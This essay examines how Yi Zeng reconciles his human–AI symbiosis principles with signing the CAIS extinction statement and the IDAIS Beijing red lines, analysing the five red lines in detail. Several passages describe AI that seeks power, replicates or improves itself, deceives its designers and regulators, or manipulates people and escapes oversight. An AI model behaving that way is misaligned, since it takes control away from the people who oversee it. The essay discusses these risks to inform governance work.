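# Chinese advocates of human–AI symbiosis who signed extinction-risk and red-line statements

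## The signatories and the question their signatures raise

Yi Zeng is a Chinese computer scientist who works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics and governance. In January 2023 he and two colleagues published the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), a set of rules for a society that humans would one day share with machines at least as intelligent as themselves. They hoped that a machine built to these rules could become "a relatively safer partner for humans". Four months later Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In Beijing in March 2024, he signed a longer statement in which Chinese and Western scientists called for fixed limits on what any AI system may do.

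These positions seem at first to conflict. The extinction statement groups the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which are things to prevent, while symbiosis treats AI as a partner whose interests count. Zeng's principles include duties that humans would owe to advanced AI, such as respect for its privacy. They also include clauses on safety and legal constraint, so the contrast is less stark than the titles suggest. Still, a reader of the principles alone would probably not expect their lead drafter to sign the extinction statement soon afterwards.

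### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across all cognitive abilities, and superintelligence is AI that exceeds humans across all of them. These definitions follow the 2023 principles, which distinguish both from "machine intelligence", their term for nearly all present-day AI. According to the principles, machine intelligence is lifeless information processing, while AGI and superintelligence would be alive.

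Zeng has since moved that boundary. In 2023 he treated AGI as a prospective member of society. In an interview that China Daily published in February 2026, he described it as an information-processing tool that generalises well and approaches or reaches human intelligence, and he reserved life-like status for superintelligence. The term "AGI" therefore has different meanings in his 2023 and 2026 texts.

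Alignment is the work of getting an AI system's goals and conduct to match what humans intend and value. A system is under control if it stays within limits that humans set and can enforce, whatever its goals. Either can exist without the other, since guards can control prisoners who don't share their aims, and colleagues can share aims without anyone enforcing limits on them.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, crushing loss to all future generations. Extinction is the only kind of existential catastrophe that the 2023 statement mentions, whereas the scientists in Beijing wrote about catastrophic and existential risks together. A red line is a limit on what AI may do, or be able to do, that nobody may cross whatever the benefit. Ordinary regulation, by contrast, may let a developer exceed a limit by paying a fine or by showing that the gains outweigh the harm.

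### The two statements and who signed them

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit whose stated mission is to reduce societal-scale risks from AI. It released its statement on 30 May 2023 and kept collecting signatures afterwards, checking each signatory's identity by email. When the technology news site TechNode reported the release, more than 370 AI experts and industry professionals had signed, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. TechNode counted three Chinese experts: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng. CAIS's October 2024 list has five more people with posts in mainland China. One of them, Hengjin Cai of Wuhan University, was deputy director of what appears to be the same professional committee on "mind computation" that Zeng chaired.

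The Beijing statement came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists discuss extreme risks from AI and sign a joint text at the end. Two of the four people who convened the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, were Tsinghua professors: Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who had signed the CAIS statement. The other two were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum organises the series and takes no money from corporate AI labs. There had been five meetings by June 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

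The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute, as local partner. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the first day's discussion ended in the consensus statement. Its red lines cover AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though organisers tend to describe their own events this way.

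IDAIS lists about two dozen signatories for Beijing, thirteen of them Chinese. The table below sets these thirteen beside the eight from the CAIS list. It includes anyone listed with a post in mainland China, plus Fu Ying, a former diplomat for whom IDAIS gives no post. It leaves out a few scholars at Hong Kong universities and one ByteDance researcher whose country the CAIS list does not give. Some names appear in different orders on the two lists. Zeng Yi and Yi Zeng are the same man, as are Zhang Yaqin and Ya-Qin Zhang. The last column records only authorship of the 2023 principles or of a 2025 paper in which Zeng and others propose that humans and superintelligence should shape their values together.

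| Signatory | CAIS statement, 2023 | Beijing red lines, 2024 | Author of a symbiosis text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Yes, at release | Yes | Both texts, as lead author |
| Ya-Qin Zhang (Tsinghua University) | Yes, at release | Yes | No |
| Yang Yaodong (Peking University) | Not listed | Yes | 2025 paper, as co-author |
| Xianyuan Zhan (Tsinghua University) | Yes, at release | Not listed | No |
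| Jianyi Zhang (Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute), Hongwei Qin (SenseTime), Hengjin Cai (Wuhan University), Brian Tse (Concordia AI), Alvin Wang Graylin (HTC China) | On the 2024 list | Not listed | No |
| Andrew Yao and Xue Lan (Tsinghua University); Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI); Fu Ying; Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI); Li Hang (ByteDance); Tian Tian (RealAI); Tian Suning (China Broadband Capital) | Not listed | Yes | No |

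That makes nineteen people. Two of them, Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang, signed both statements, and two, Zeng and Yang, signed or co-wrote a symbiosis text. Only Zeng did all three, though a few others might qualify if essays, interviews and speeches also counted.

Yang comes closest to being a second case. He runs an alignment laboratory at Peking University and signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing and, later the same year, in Venice. He was then fifth of sixteen authors on *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which set out the plan for shared values. But besides Peking University, Yang gives two affiliations on the paper, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, and Zeng is the founding head of both. As a colleague who joined a sixteen-author paper, Yang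 probably did not arrive at Zeng's combination of views independently, although he presumably has no strong objection to it.

Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, also fits only partly, but in a different way. His signatures all support warnings or restraint. Besides the two statements in the table, he signed at the first IDAIS meeting, in Venice and in London. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names him and Yao among the signatories of an October 2025 call to stop developing superintelligence, which went further than either statement in the table.

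By contrast, Zeng's co-authors on symbiosis, Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun, are not on the IDAIS list. Both drafted the 2023 principles with him and co-wrote the 2025 paper. Few people besides Zeng and, to a lesser degree, Yang both write about living with AI and sign warnings about it.

The Beijing signatures can still be representative of Chinese concern about AI risk, because few people are behind that concern. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and counts the signing of the CAIS statement by prominent Chinese figures as one step in its growth. Three of the thirteen who signed in Beijing came from BAAI, the host institute, and four came from business.

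### Zeng's posts

Zeng's opinions deserve so much attention mainly because he holds several offices. SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a profile for an AI conference in Singapore, lists him as professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He is a board member of China's national governance committee for next-generation AI. He has also served on the United Nations advisory body on AI as an expert, and on expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

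He had a hand in earlier Chinese texts as well. The biographical note attached to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's principles credits him as lead author of the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles and as a contributor to the national governance principles. More recently he joined Xue Lan and Andrew Yao in the leadership of CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, so it has a reason to collect Chinese statements of alarm. The memberships are matters of record all the same.)

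Zeng therefore speaks in several capacities to Chinese officials, foreign diplomats and AI researchers. He hardly seems an outsider, but what he signs doesn't necessarily represent Chinese policy.

### Three readings

The dates rule out the simplest explanation, that Zeng changed his mind, because he would have had to do so several times, in both directions. He published the symbiosis principles in January 2023. That spring he signed an open letter, dated 22 March, that called for a pause in giant AI experiments, as MIRI notes, and then the CAIS statement. In July he warned the UN Security Council of human extinction. He signed statements at three IDAIS meetings between October 2023 and September 2024, and in 2025 he published a long paper on symbiosis.

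Some other explanation is needed for how Zeng comes to describe the aim of AI safety in two ways. In the coexistence framing, the aim is a good and lasting relationship between humans and AI, while in the control framing it is to keep AI within limits that humans set and enforce. Three explanations seem worth testing.

One reading is that the symbiosis writings and the signed statements conflict. Permanent limits imposed by one party are hard to justify if a superintelligent machine is a living partner with interests of its own, and offering it trust looks reckless if it may kill everyone. Someone could hold both views for years without having to choose, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet. Supporting this reading would take a concrete case in which one text requires what the other forbids, not just a difference in tone.

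Another possibility is that limits and symbiosis complement each other. Humans might need limits until trust exists, or in case it never does, with symbiosis as the longer-term goal. Zeng seems to see it this way. He titled one set of lecture slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, and an early slide runs from "risk prevention" to "optimizing symbiosis". The slides are good evidence of what he believes, but whether the two ideas do fit together depends on whether he can say when the limits apply, who enforces them and what would allow humans to relax them.

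The third possibility is that the two framings serve different audiences at home and abroad. Zeng has many audiences in both places. I-AIIG, Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, reports that he spoke at an event on existential risk chaired by the American senator Bernie Sanders, while the interviewer for the February 2026 piece was a commentator at *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. He also appears to think that the audiences differ. In the lecture slides, he sketches three long-term relationships with AI, as tool, as partner, and as competitor or enemy, and seems to attribute the last to most Western countries in a label beside it. If this explanation is right, the emphasis should depend more on the venue and language than on the subject. A crude version, with harmony for China and extinction for foreigners, is already doubtful because Chinese officials in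 Beijing received the red lines the day after the scientists agreed on them.

The readings can all be true. A theory that reconciles limits on AI with human–AI partnership in principle may still fail in a particular case, and someone who sincerely believes in both may still choose which to present first.

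## What symbiosis means in Zeng's principles

Whether fixed limits on AI are compatible with symbiosis depends on what Zeng means by the word. He describes a society in which conscious machines would be members alongside humans, animals and plants, and humans and machines would have duties to each other. Hardly any of this applies to the AI that people use today.

### From harmony to a symbiotic society

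Zeng had been working towards the 2023 principles for some years. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), an early paper from his project to collect and compare AI ethics codes, already lists the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which he helped draft, call for research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature. The clause on strategic designs treats AI as something to design well and gives it no standing of its own.

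Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked Zeng what people could learn from the crisis. He replied that humans are "only a portion of the ecosystem" and should join hands "for the symbiotic societies". In the same short interview, about three years before he signed the extinction statement, he also warned of catastrophic risks on the way to AGI and superintelligence. The symbiosis he had in mind, though, was probably among people, and between people and nature.

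Zeng set out most of the present idea in a November 2020 talk, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, whose slides are on the German Ethics Council's website. He placed existing goals for AI on a line from human-centred to "ecology/cosmos" centred, apparently with his own goal of "optimizing symbiosis" at the ecology/cosmos end. Another slide shows future beings emerging as machines become more like humans and humans become more like machines. He called these beings "conscious living becomings" and counted AGI, superintelligence and augmented humans among them. The slides do not list what these beings would owe one another, and such a list is the main thing the principles added in January 2023.

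Zeng takes part of his vocabulary from older traditions. He traces harmony to Confucian thought of around 500 BCE, and his later lecture slides present the Confucian exemplary person, the Daoist "man of pure soul" and the Buddha as models for AGI and superintelligence. These models explain his choice of words better than they support his argument, since an ideal of virtue is not evidence that a machine would attain it. Zeng (2021) also found harmony in Japanese, South Korean and African philosophy, and thought that this shared understanding could inspire coexistence between humans and AI.

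### Who would belong

The society has an inner circle of five forms of intelligent life, which the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance calls its "human-based" core. Three of them start from human beings:

- humans as evolution has made them
- humans who have extended their intelligence with technology such as brain–computer interfaces
- digital humans, meaning copies of people that live in a digital world after brain simulation or the uploading of consciousness

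The other two, AGI and superintelligence, start from machines. "Human-based" therefore means that every member of the core either descends from humans or is modeled on human intelligence, not that humans are in charge. Present-day machine intelligence is also modeled on humans, but the drafters class it as inanimate and leave it outside the core, where it serves the other five.

The wider society also includes non-human animals, plants, artificial animals and artificial plants, which brings the total to nine forms. People may want artificial pets for company, but the principles would also include artificial animals because they would be alive. The list also leaves room for forms of life that nobody has thought of yet.

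Under Zeng's principles, the society is truly sustainable only if at least these nine forms can coexist. If people got on well with superintelligence but drove animals and plants to extinction, the society would not meet this condition, so symbiosis in this sense is partly an environmental programme. Only members of the core have duties, however, which excludes animals and plants.

### What the members owe each other

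The drafters give AGI and superintelligence the longest list of principles, and they address some of it to designers more than to machines.

| Who must follow them | Principles |
|---|---|
| AGI and superintelligence (11) | Nature-inspired humanisation; artificial consciousness; artificial emotion; empathy and altruism; safety; respect for privacy; avoiding bias and misunderstanding of humans; enabling human transformation; common morality and ethics; constraint mechanisms; existence protection |
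| Humans (6) | Respect for life; empathy; respect for AI's privacy; avoiding bias and discrimination; creators' responsibility; legal adaptation |
| Both (5) | Mutual trust; cooperation; respecting each other's values, rights and autonomy; respecting different kinds and levels of intelligence; working for a lasting symbiosis |

Empathy and altruism are central to the principles for machines. AGI and superintelligence should equal or exceed humans in both, so that the society can be trustworthy and friendly. The safety principle forbids them to harm humans or to stand by while humans come to harm, much like Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, but adds that protecting people must not endanger human society. Under "constraint mechanisms," they must also comply with laws and other limits, above all those of human society.

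The principle on common morality requires AGI and superintelligence to follow human morality as far as possible and, where other life forms cannot understand morality, to "regulate and constrain their behaviors". The drafters presumably had animals in mind, but a superintelligence might decide that humans don't understand morality either, at least not as well as it does. One of the shared principles guards against this by forbidding any member to deprive another of its autonomy because of its level of intelligence.

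Humans would have to respect life in general, including by promoting biodiversity, moderating their demands on nature and protecting artificial animals and plants. The empathy principle for humans is a version of the golden rule, under which they should not do to other forms of life what they would not want done to themselves. As creators, they would have to check and verify the intelligent beings they help to build. They would also have to write new laws, because the drafters think traditional ones won't be enough for a society with such different members.

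The shared duties include mutual trust, which is supposed to grow through communication and suitable transparency. The more intelligent party has most of the responsibility for this and must find ways to explain itself that the others can understand. Humans, augmented and digital humans, AGI and superintelligence would all take part in making the society's laws, which matters a good deal when the principles are read alongside the red lines.

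The partnership is hardly one of equals. Humans must respect an AI's privacy only while the AI poses no actual challenge to human safety, and an AI whose secrets concern humans must explain itself. Humans must also respect the dignity and autonomy of AI, but only "on the premise of not harming humans". An AI may not use or share private human information without explicit informed consent, and the principles state no exception to this rule. Other advocates of symbiosis go further. *Emergent Machine Ethics* (2025), by Yamakawa, Endo and two colleagues, contrasts a "Control Paradigm", which keeps AI under human control, with a "Symbiosis Paradigm", which aims at an egalitarian relationship. Zeng's principles don't fit neatly into either paradigm, because they make constraint one of the conditions for joining the partnership.

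The lists include no means of enforcement, and in 2025 Zeng and colleagues described them as "a very initial design" that generations of humans and AI should revise together. The principles are therefore evidence of what Zeng hopes for, but they don't set out a plan for achieving it.

### Teamwork, human-centred AI and harmony

Engineers have used "symbiosis" for decades in a more modest sense. In 1960, the American psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider used "man-computer symbiosis" to mean a division of labour in which people set the goals and computers do the routine work. The computer in this arrangement has no interests, and people have no obligations to it.

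Recent European work on "symbiotic AI" is similar in this respect. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025) reviews the literature and identifies trustworthiness, robustness and sustainability as properties for systems that developers build to comply with the EU's AI Act. All three are qualities of a product. In *A Human-Centred Approach to Symbiotic AI*, Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi want to restore human-centredness to the governance of such systems.

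Zeng and his co-drafters, by contrast, wrote that the vision of human-centred AI "needs to be refined" to prepare for the future, because humans will probably no longer be at the top of the intelligence pyramid. In the 2025 paper, Zeng and colleagues also expect AGI and superintelligence to move beyond today's human-centric values, and humans to change their values too. Yet in the same section they envision a superintelligence that "remains fundamentally human-centric". Perhaps they mean that humans would keep a special place without being the only beings who count, but they don't spell this out there or say whose interests would win in a conflict.

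"Harmony" can also be a slogan that commits the speaker to very little. China's official 2019 governance principles, in DigiChina's translation, open with "harmony and friendliness" and connect it with the common well-being of humanity, which anyone can agree to. Zeng's version names the parties and gives each of them obligations, some unwelcome. A person who accepts it has to accept that a machine may one day have a claim to privacy.

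### Why present-day AI does not count

Zeng does not extend such claims to chatbots. Shen (2023) reported Zeng's reasoning in *对话曾毅* ("A Dialogue with Zeng Yi"), written for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* four months after the principles came out. Zeng argued that a large language model has no concept of "I". Without a self, it cannot tell itself from others, so it cannot take another's point of view, feel empathy or really understand emotion. In his view, if a user types that they are unhappy and the model asks how it can cheer them up, it has only connected one piece of text with another.

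In the 2020 talk, Zeng made the same point about a system with more power over people, the algorithms that Chinese food-delivery platforms used to set delivery times. The algorithms kept cutting the time allowed, on the basis that if some riders could go faster, others could too, and the platforms fined riders who were late. Zeng observed that such a system doesn't understand what speeding up means for a rider, or take into account that the rider may break traffic rules and die as a result.

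In the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), the text of his Security Council briefing, Zeng argued that nobody can trust present-day AI as a responsible agent. It may assist human decisions but must not replace them, least of all decisions to kill. He also objected to chatbots that write "I think", because there is no "I" in them. Zeng therefore wants humans to control the AI that exists today, which removes much of the apparent conflict between his symbiosis writings and his signatures and leaves a question only about future systems.

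The distinction is hard to apply because it depends on inner life, not performance. In his later slides, Zeng quotes Alan Turing's idea that a machine that behaves as intelligently as a human is as intelligent as a human, and asks whether people should question it. He clearly thinks they should. But if behaviour doesn't settle the matter, people would need a test for life or consciousness to know when their duties towards a machine had begun, and the principles don't contain one.

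The two categories also leave a gap. The 2023 scheme places lifeless machine intelligence "at a lower level of intelligence" and living AGI and superintelligence above it, so a system that outperformed people at most things but had no self would fit neither category. Zeng's 2026 description of AGI as a tool partly fills the gap, but it leaves unclear what "AGI" means in the phrase "AGI and superintelligence" in his own principles.

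### Tool, partner or enemy

The scheme of tool, partner and enemy in Zeng's lecture slides goes back to the 2020 talk. CGTN (2024), the Chinese state broadcaster's international arm, describes it as a triangle and calls the partner a "quasi-member" of society. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *What Lies Ahead As We Embrace AI?* (2024), which covers the same interview, reports that Zeng expects AI to remain a tool in the short term and perhaps to become a quasi-member in the long run. The article cites as an example the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2017 ethical guidelines, under which an AI must follow the ethical rules written for humans to become a member or quasi-member of society.

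Zeng has used the scheme for two purposes. In 2020 the slide's title referred to a "global understanding" of the relationship, and the label about Western countries was already there. By November 2025 he was presenting the three roles as possible futures. In Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, an account of a lecture and interview at Peking University, he says that which of them comes about depends above all on how people choose to build AI now. A Chinese scientist could leave it to Westerners to deal with a Western perception of AI as an enemy, but he has every reason to sign a warning if AI could become one.

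The cultural claim is also the weaker of the two. Younas (2025), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives it some support in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, arguing that many non-Western traditions see the arrival of a powerful new being as an occasion for humility and moral renewal more than as a threat. The examples come from Islamic eschatology, Confucian thought, and Indigenous American and African cosmologies. Some are unconvincing. One is the Dajjal, the false messiah of Islamic tradition, who is not a reassuring figure. Another is the dinosaurs, which came and went without a "moral apocalypse" but did go extinct. Old stories about powerful beings are also poor evidence of how people in those cultures regard AI today, and surveys would be better.

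### The argument for preparing, and where it is weak

Zeng and his co-drafters never set out their case as a formal argument, but their introduction and his later remarks supply one:

1. AI may come to surpass humans in every cognitive ability.
2. How humans treat other forms of life affects how such an AI would treat humans.
3. An AI that surpassed humans in every ability would probably surpass them in empathy as well.
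4. Humans should therefore prepare now to coexist with it.

The claim that AI will surpass humans in every ability is stronger than the claim that it will surpass them in many. It fits a view of intelligence as a single scale on which machines rise until they pass us. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses an oddity of this view, which ranks a narrow AI below humans even when it beats them at its own task. Future systems could be just as uneven, far ahead of people in mathematics or strategy and behind them elsewhere. Zeng can accept most of this, because his argument requires only that AI could surpass humans in every ability. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, report a 2021 survey in which the most common forecast put AGI around 2050, and they warn that it could come sooner. Uneven abilities are a bigger problem for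 the part of the argument that concerns empathy.

A more distinctive claim in the 2023 principles is that a superior newcomer is less likely to live in harmony with humans if humans cannot live in harmony with the life that already exists. In a March 2024 interview that MIRI quotes, Zeng said that AGI or superintelligence "will see humans as humans see ants". He developed the comparison at Yenching Academy, saying that when someone asks a generative AI model how humans relate to ants, it generally lists uses for them, as medicine, an ingredient in jam or animal feed. He thought this reflected the human habit of dividing the world into users and used.

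As the example suggests, a model that learns from human records also learns how the strong treat the weak, and it might treat people the same way when it is the stronger party. But learning that people exploit ants is different from concluding that one should exploit people, just as historians can study conquest without wanting to conquer anyone. The comparison with ants is also flawed in an important way, because ants did not design us. The computer scientist Conitzer imagines what it would mean to align humans with ants, which ants could never attempt. Zeng and colleagues make much the same point about gorillas, which have no effective way to shape human behaviour, whereas humans can still shape superintelligence.

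If that is right, how people design and train an AI probably matters more than their record with other species. Zeng could reply that the record is part of the training, since humans supply the data. That seems fair, but it makes the treatment of animals one influence among many. This is a much weaker claim than the one in the 2025 paper, where the data humans provide, their coexistence with nature and the way they interact with AI "will fundamentally determine" how superintelligence treats them.

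The step from intelligence to empathy is the weakest. The drafters reason that superintelligence exceeds humans in every cognitive ability, including social intelligence, and that its empathy and altruism will therefore also "likely far surpass" ours. One problem is that if a machine must be more altruistic than people to count as superintelligence, the premise is true by definition but doesn't rule out the machine we should worry about, which exceeds humans at everything except altruism and is just as dangerous whether or not we call it superintelligence.

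Altruism isn't obviously an ability, either. "Empathy" covers both working out what someone feels and caring about it. Working it out is a skill that good confidence tricksters also have, and it may well improve with intelligence. Caring is closer to a goal, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The two can be separated even in people. Zeng and colleagues themselves cite a study of patients with brain lesions that reports a "double dissociation" between emotional and cognitive empathy, in which damage to one area can impair the first and spare the second, while damage to another area does the reverse.

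They also concede that a superintelligence with a strong grasp of other minds would better understand what humans want but could use that grasp to deceive and manipulate them and escape their oversight. They add that language models can already induce false beliefs in others. They trace morality to mammals' care for their young, which gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. On that account, empathy came from a particular evolutionary history, which machines lack, and not from intelligence itself.

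Zeng argues that people will have to build empathy into AI. The 2023 principles already suggest this, because a duty to design empathetic AI would be unnecessary if empathy came automatically with intelligence. In 2025 Zeng and colleagues wrote that there would be "no guarantee" of harmony. They wanted developers to give AI a sense of self and empathy early, while humans can still control it, much as adults teach a child, so that it keeps some feeling for weaker beings as it grows stronger. But children already have a mammal's social instincts, and it is unclear whether a machine can acquire a substitute.

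In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng mentions the hope that superintelligence will be "superaltruistic", then asks what happens if it is "super-malevolent". So he still aims for empathy but no longer confidently predicts it. According to MIRI, he said at the April 2026 panel with Sanders that there is no practical way yet to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk.

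Someone who agreed with him about that might conclude that nobody should build it. Preparing to coexist seems to assume it will arrive, and the principles go further by calling on designers to bring about conscious AI gradually. The drafters reasoned that a conscious being can make safer decisions, based on true understanding. In the 2026 China Daily interview, however, Zeng expects the autonomous consciousness of superintelligence to make many of its thoughts incomprehensible to humans and the system harder to control. Both could be true if consciousness brings understanding and independence together, but Zeng's expectation is at least a reason not to hurry towards conscious AI.

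In the same interview, Zeng says that countries with advanced AI have a greater responsibility to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence, and that it is better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety. He does not say that nobody should ever build it. When Shen asked him in 2023 whether humans could keep AI as a tool forever, Zeng talked about what people must do with the AI that is already a tool, but did not say whether it could remain one.

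Preparation is still sensible as a hedge. Somebody may build superintelligence whatever Zeng recommends, and people who had thought about how to live with it would probably cope better than people who hadn't. This more modest case doesn't assume that the machine will be kind. But if nobody can foresee how a far more capable being will regard humans, they have reason to want limits on it as well as good relations with it.

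## What the extinction statement and the Beijing red lines commit a signatory to

Zeng committed himself to much more by signing the Beijing statement than by signing the extinction statement. Neither has legal force, so a signature only endorses a view of what governments and developers should do. The extinction statement contains one such view, while the Beijing statement contains five prohibitions and a plan for enforcing them.

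### A claim about priority

The CAIS signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. It also names no cause. Some signatories may fear a machine that escapes its operators, and others a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. The statement includes no timetable or remedy and does not mention control.

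The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept the statement short. It explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe AI risks while so many others were being discussed, and that a succinct statement might open up the subject. It also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts were worried. A longer text would have done this less well, because each added claim gives some people a reason not to sign.

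The extinction statement commits its signatories to little. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it and went on building more powerful systems, so a signature is no evidence that a person wants to stop AI development or even slow it down. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which the signatories did not sign, goes further than the one-sentence statement. Its headline puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the risk as well as its priority. In the release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also calls for guardrails, new institutions and as much effort as the world has put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

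Someone who believes in partnership with AI can therefore sign the extinction statement without contradiction, and can regard preparing for symbiosis as one way of reducing the risk. Signing would be awkward only for a person who was sure that superintelligence will be kind. Zeng leans that way in his 2023 principles, but he calls its superior empathy only likely. He can still consistently sign, since even a small chance of human extinction can justify making prevention a global priority. His signature is thus weak evidence that his two commitments conflict.

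### The five Beijing lines

The text signed in Beijing, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is much more specific than the extinction statement. Its signatories warn of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes" from misuse and loss of control. They propose red lines as a way for countries to coordinate, and say that later meetings would add to the five listed below.

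| Line | What the text rules out | Ability or action | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copying or improving itself, including by creating other AI at least as capable | Ability | "explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Power seeking | Acting to gain power and influence | Action | "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | Making people better able to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Mainly an effect on what people can do | "substantially" |
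| Cyberattacks | Carrying out attacks that cause heavy financial losses or similar harm | Ability | "autonomously", "serious" |
| Deception | Misleading designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | Ability | "consistently" |

A ban on an ability is stricter than a ban on an action. A system that could copy itself but never did so would still break the replication line, and developers can in principle test for the ability before release. But "able" is ambiguous. A model may know how to copy files and still be unable to copy itself, because it runs on secure servers and cannot reach its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If containing the model is enough, good security satisfies the line until someone steals or publishes the weights. If the model must lack the skill, many useful programming assistants would break it.

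Only the power-seeking line is purely about conduct. The organisers blurred this in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, which describes the scientists as wanting to prohibit the development of systems that *can* seek power. Any AI that plans well could presumably seek power if it had a reason to, so that wording would rule out most advanced AI, while the signed version rules out misbehaviour. Nobody has the job of deciding what counts as "unduly" in the signed version, but the word implies that some gains in influence are acceptable, for example when a hospital sends more patients' scans to a diagnostic system because the system has done well.

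Applying the weapons line means comparing what people can do with the AI to what they could do without it. The line includes the word "substantially" because any system that teaches chemistry helps a little. Read literally, it also covers governments, since it refers to "actors" in general, and would keep a very helpful AI out of every state's nuclear weapons laboratories. I doubt that all the signatories meant this.

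The word "autonomously" excludes tools that a human hacker directs from the cyberattack red line, but AI may already have crossed it. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the declaration from the April 2026 IDAIS meeting in London. In it, the scientists wrote that some frontier systems can now carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The scientists did not announce that anyone had crossed a red line. They called for testing before release, delays where necessary and identity checks on users. These measures would manage an ability that the Beijing signatories had said no system should have.

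The deception red line protects the other four, so an AI could lie to its users, or to its designers about an unrelated matter, without crossing it. The word "consistently" makes it even more lenient, perhaps because models already misdescribe themselves by mistake and could not meet a ban on every such error. Unfortunately, a system that consistently misled its testers would also be the hardest to catch.

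All five red lines apply to any AI system and have no expiry date. They make no exception for a system that is conscious, friendly or a member of society. Zeng's symbiosis principles depend on the distinction between living AI and mere tools, but the text he signed in Beijing doesn't include it.

### When AI helps to build AI

By late 2026, AI models write most of the code at leading laboratories, usually while engineers direct and review the work. This makes the red line on self-improvement hard to apply, because it also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, and a model that writes training code for its successor is doing part of that.

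The laboratory's work is probably permitted as long as the engineers are really in charge, since they have approved it and are taking part in it. But an engineer who accepts hundreds of changes a day cannot have thought hard about each one, and the text doesn't specify whether humans must approve every change or only the project as a whole.

The word "able" is a bigger problem, because models could cross the line even if humans had approved every change so far. Suppose the engineers keep reviewing everything while the models become good enough to do the whole job alone, and have enough access to do it. The models would then be able to improve themselves without human help. An inspector could not discover this from the laboratory's procedures and would need a test in which the models worked without people.

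The word "assistance" matters here as well. *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, the Global Call for AI Red Lines' 2025 appeal to governments, includes a similar line as an example, but it requires only "explicit human authorization" and covers only significant improvement. A director could satisfy that version by authorising a fully automated research programme and taking no further part. The Beijing version would forbid this because it requires humans to help as well as consent. That keeps people who understand the changes involved in making them, even if the machines might do better work alone.

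The worry extends beyond Western laboratories. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned there of losing control through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. I think that AI-written code under close direction does not cross the Beijing line, but that a laboratory could cross it gradually without anyone being able to say when.

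### The plan for enforcement

The Beijing signatories thought it possible to keep AI from crossing the red lines, but only with better governance and technical methods. They wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Governments would then know about the most advanced AI within their borders and have ways to stop the distribution or operation of dangerous models.

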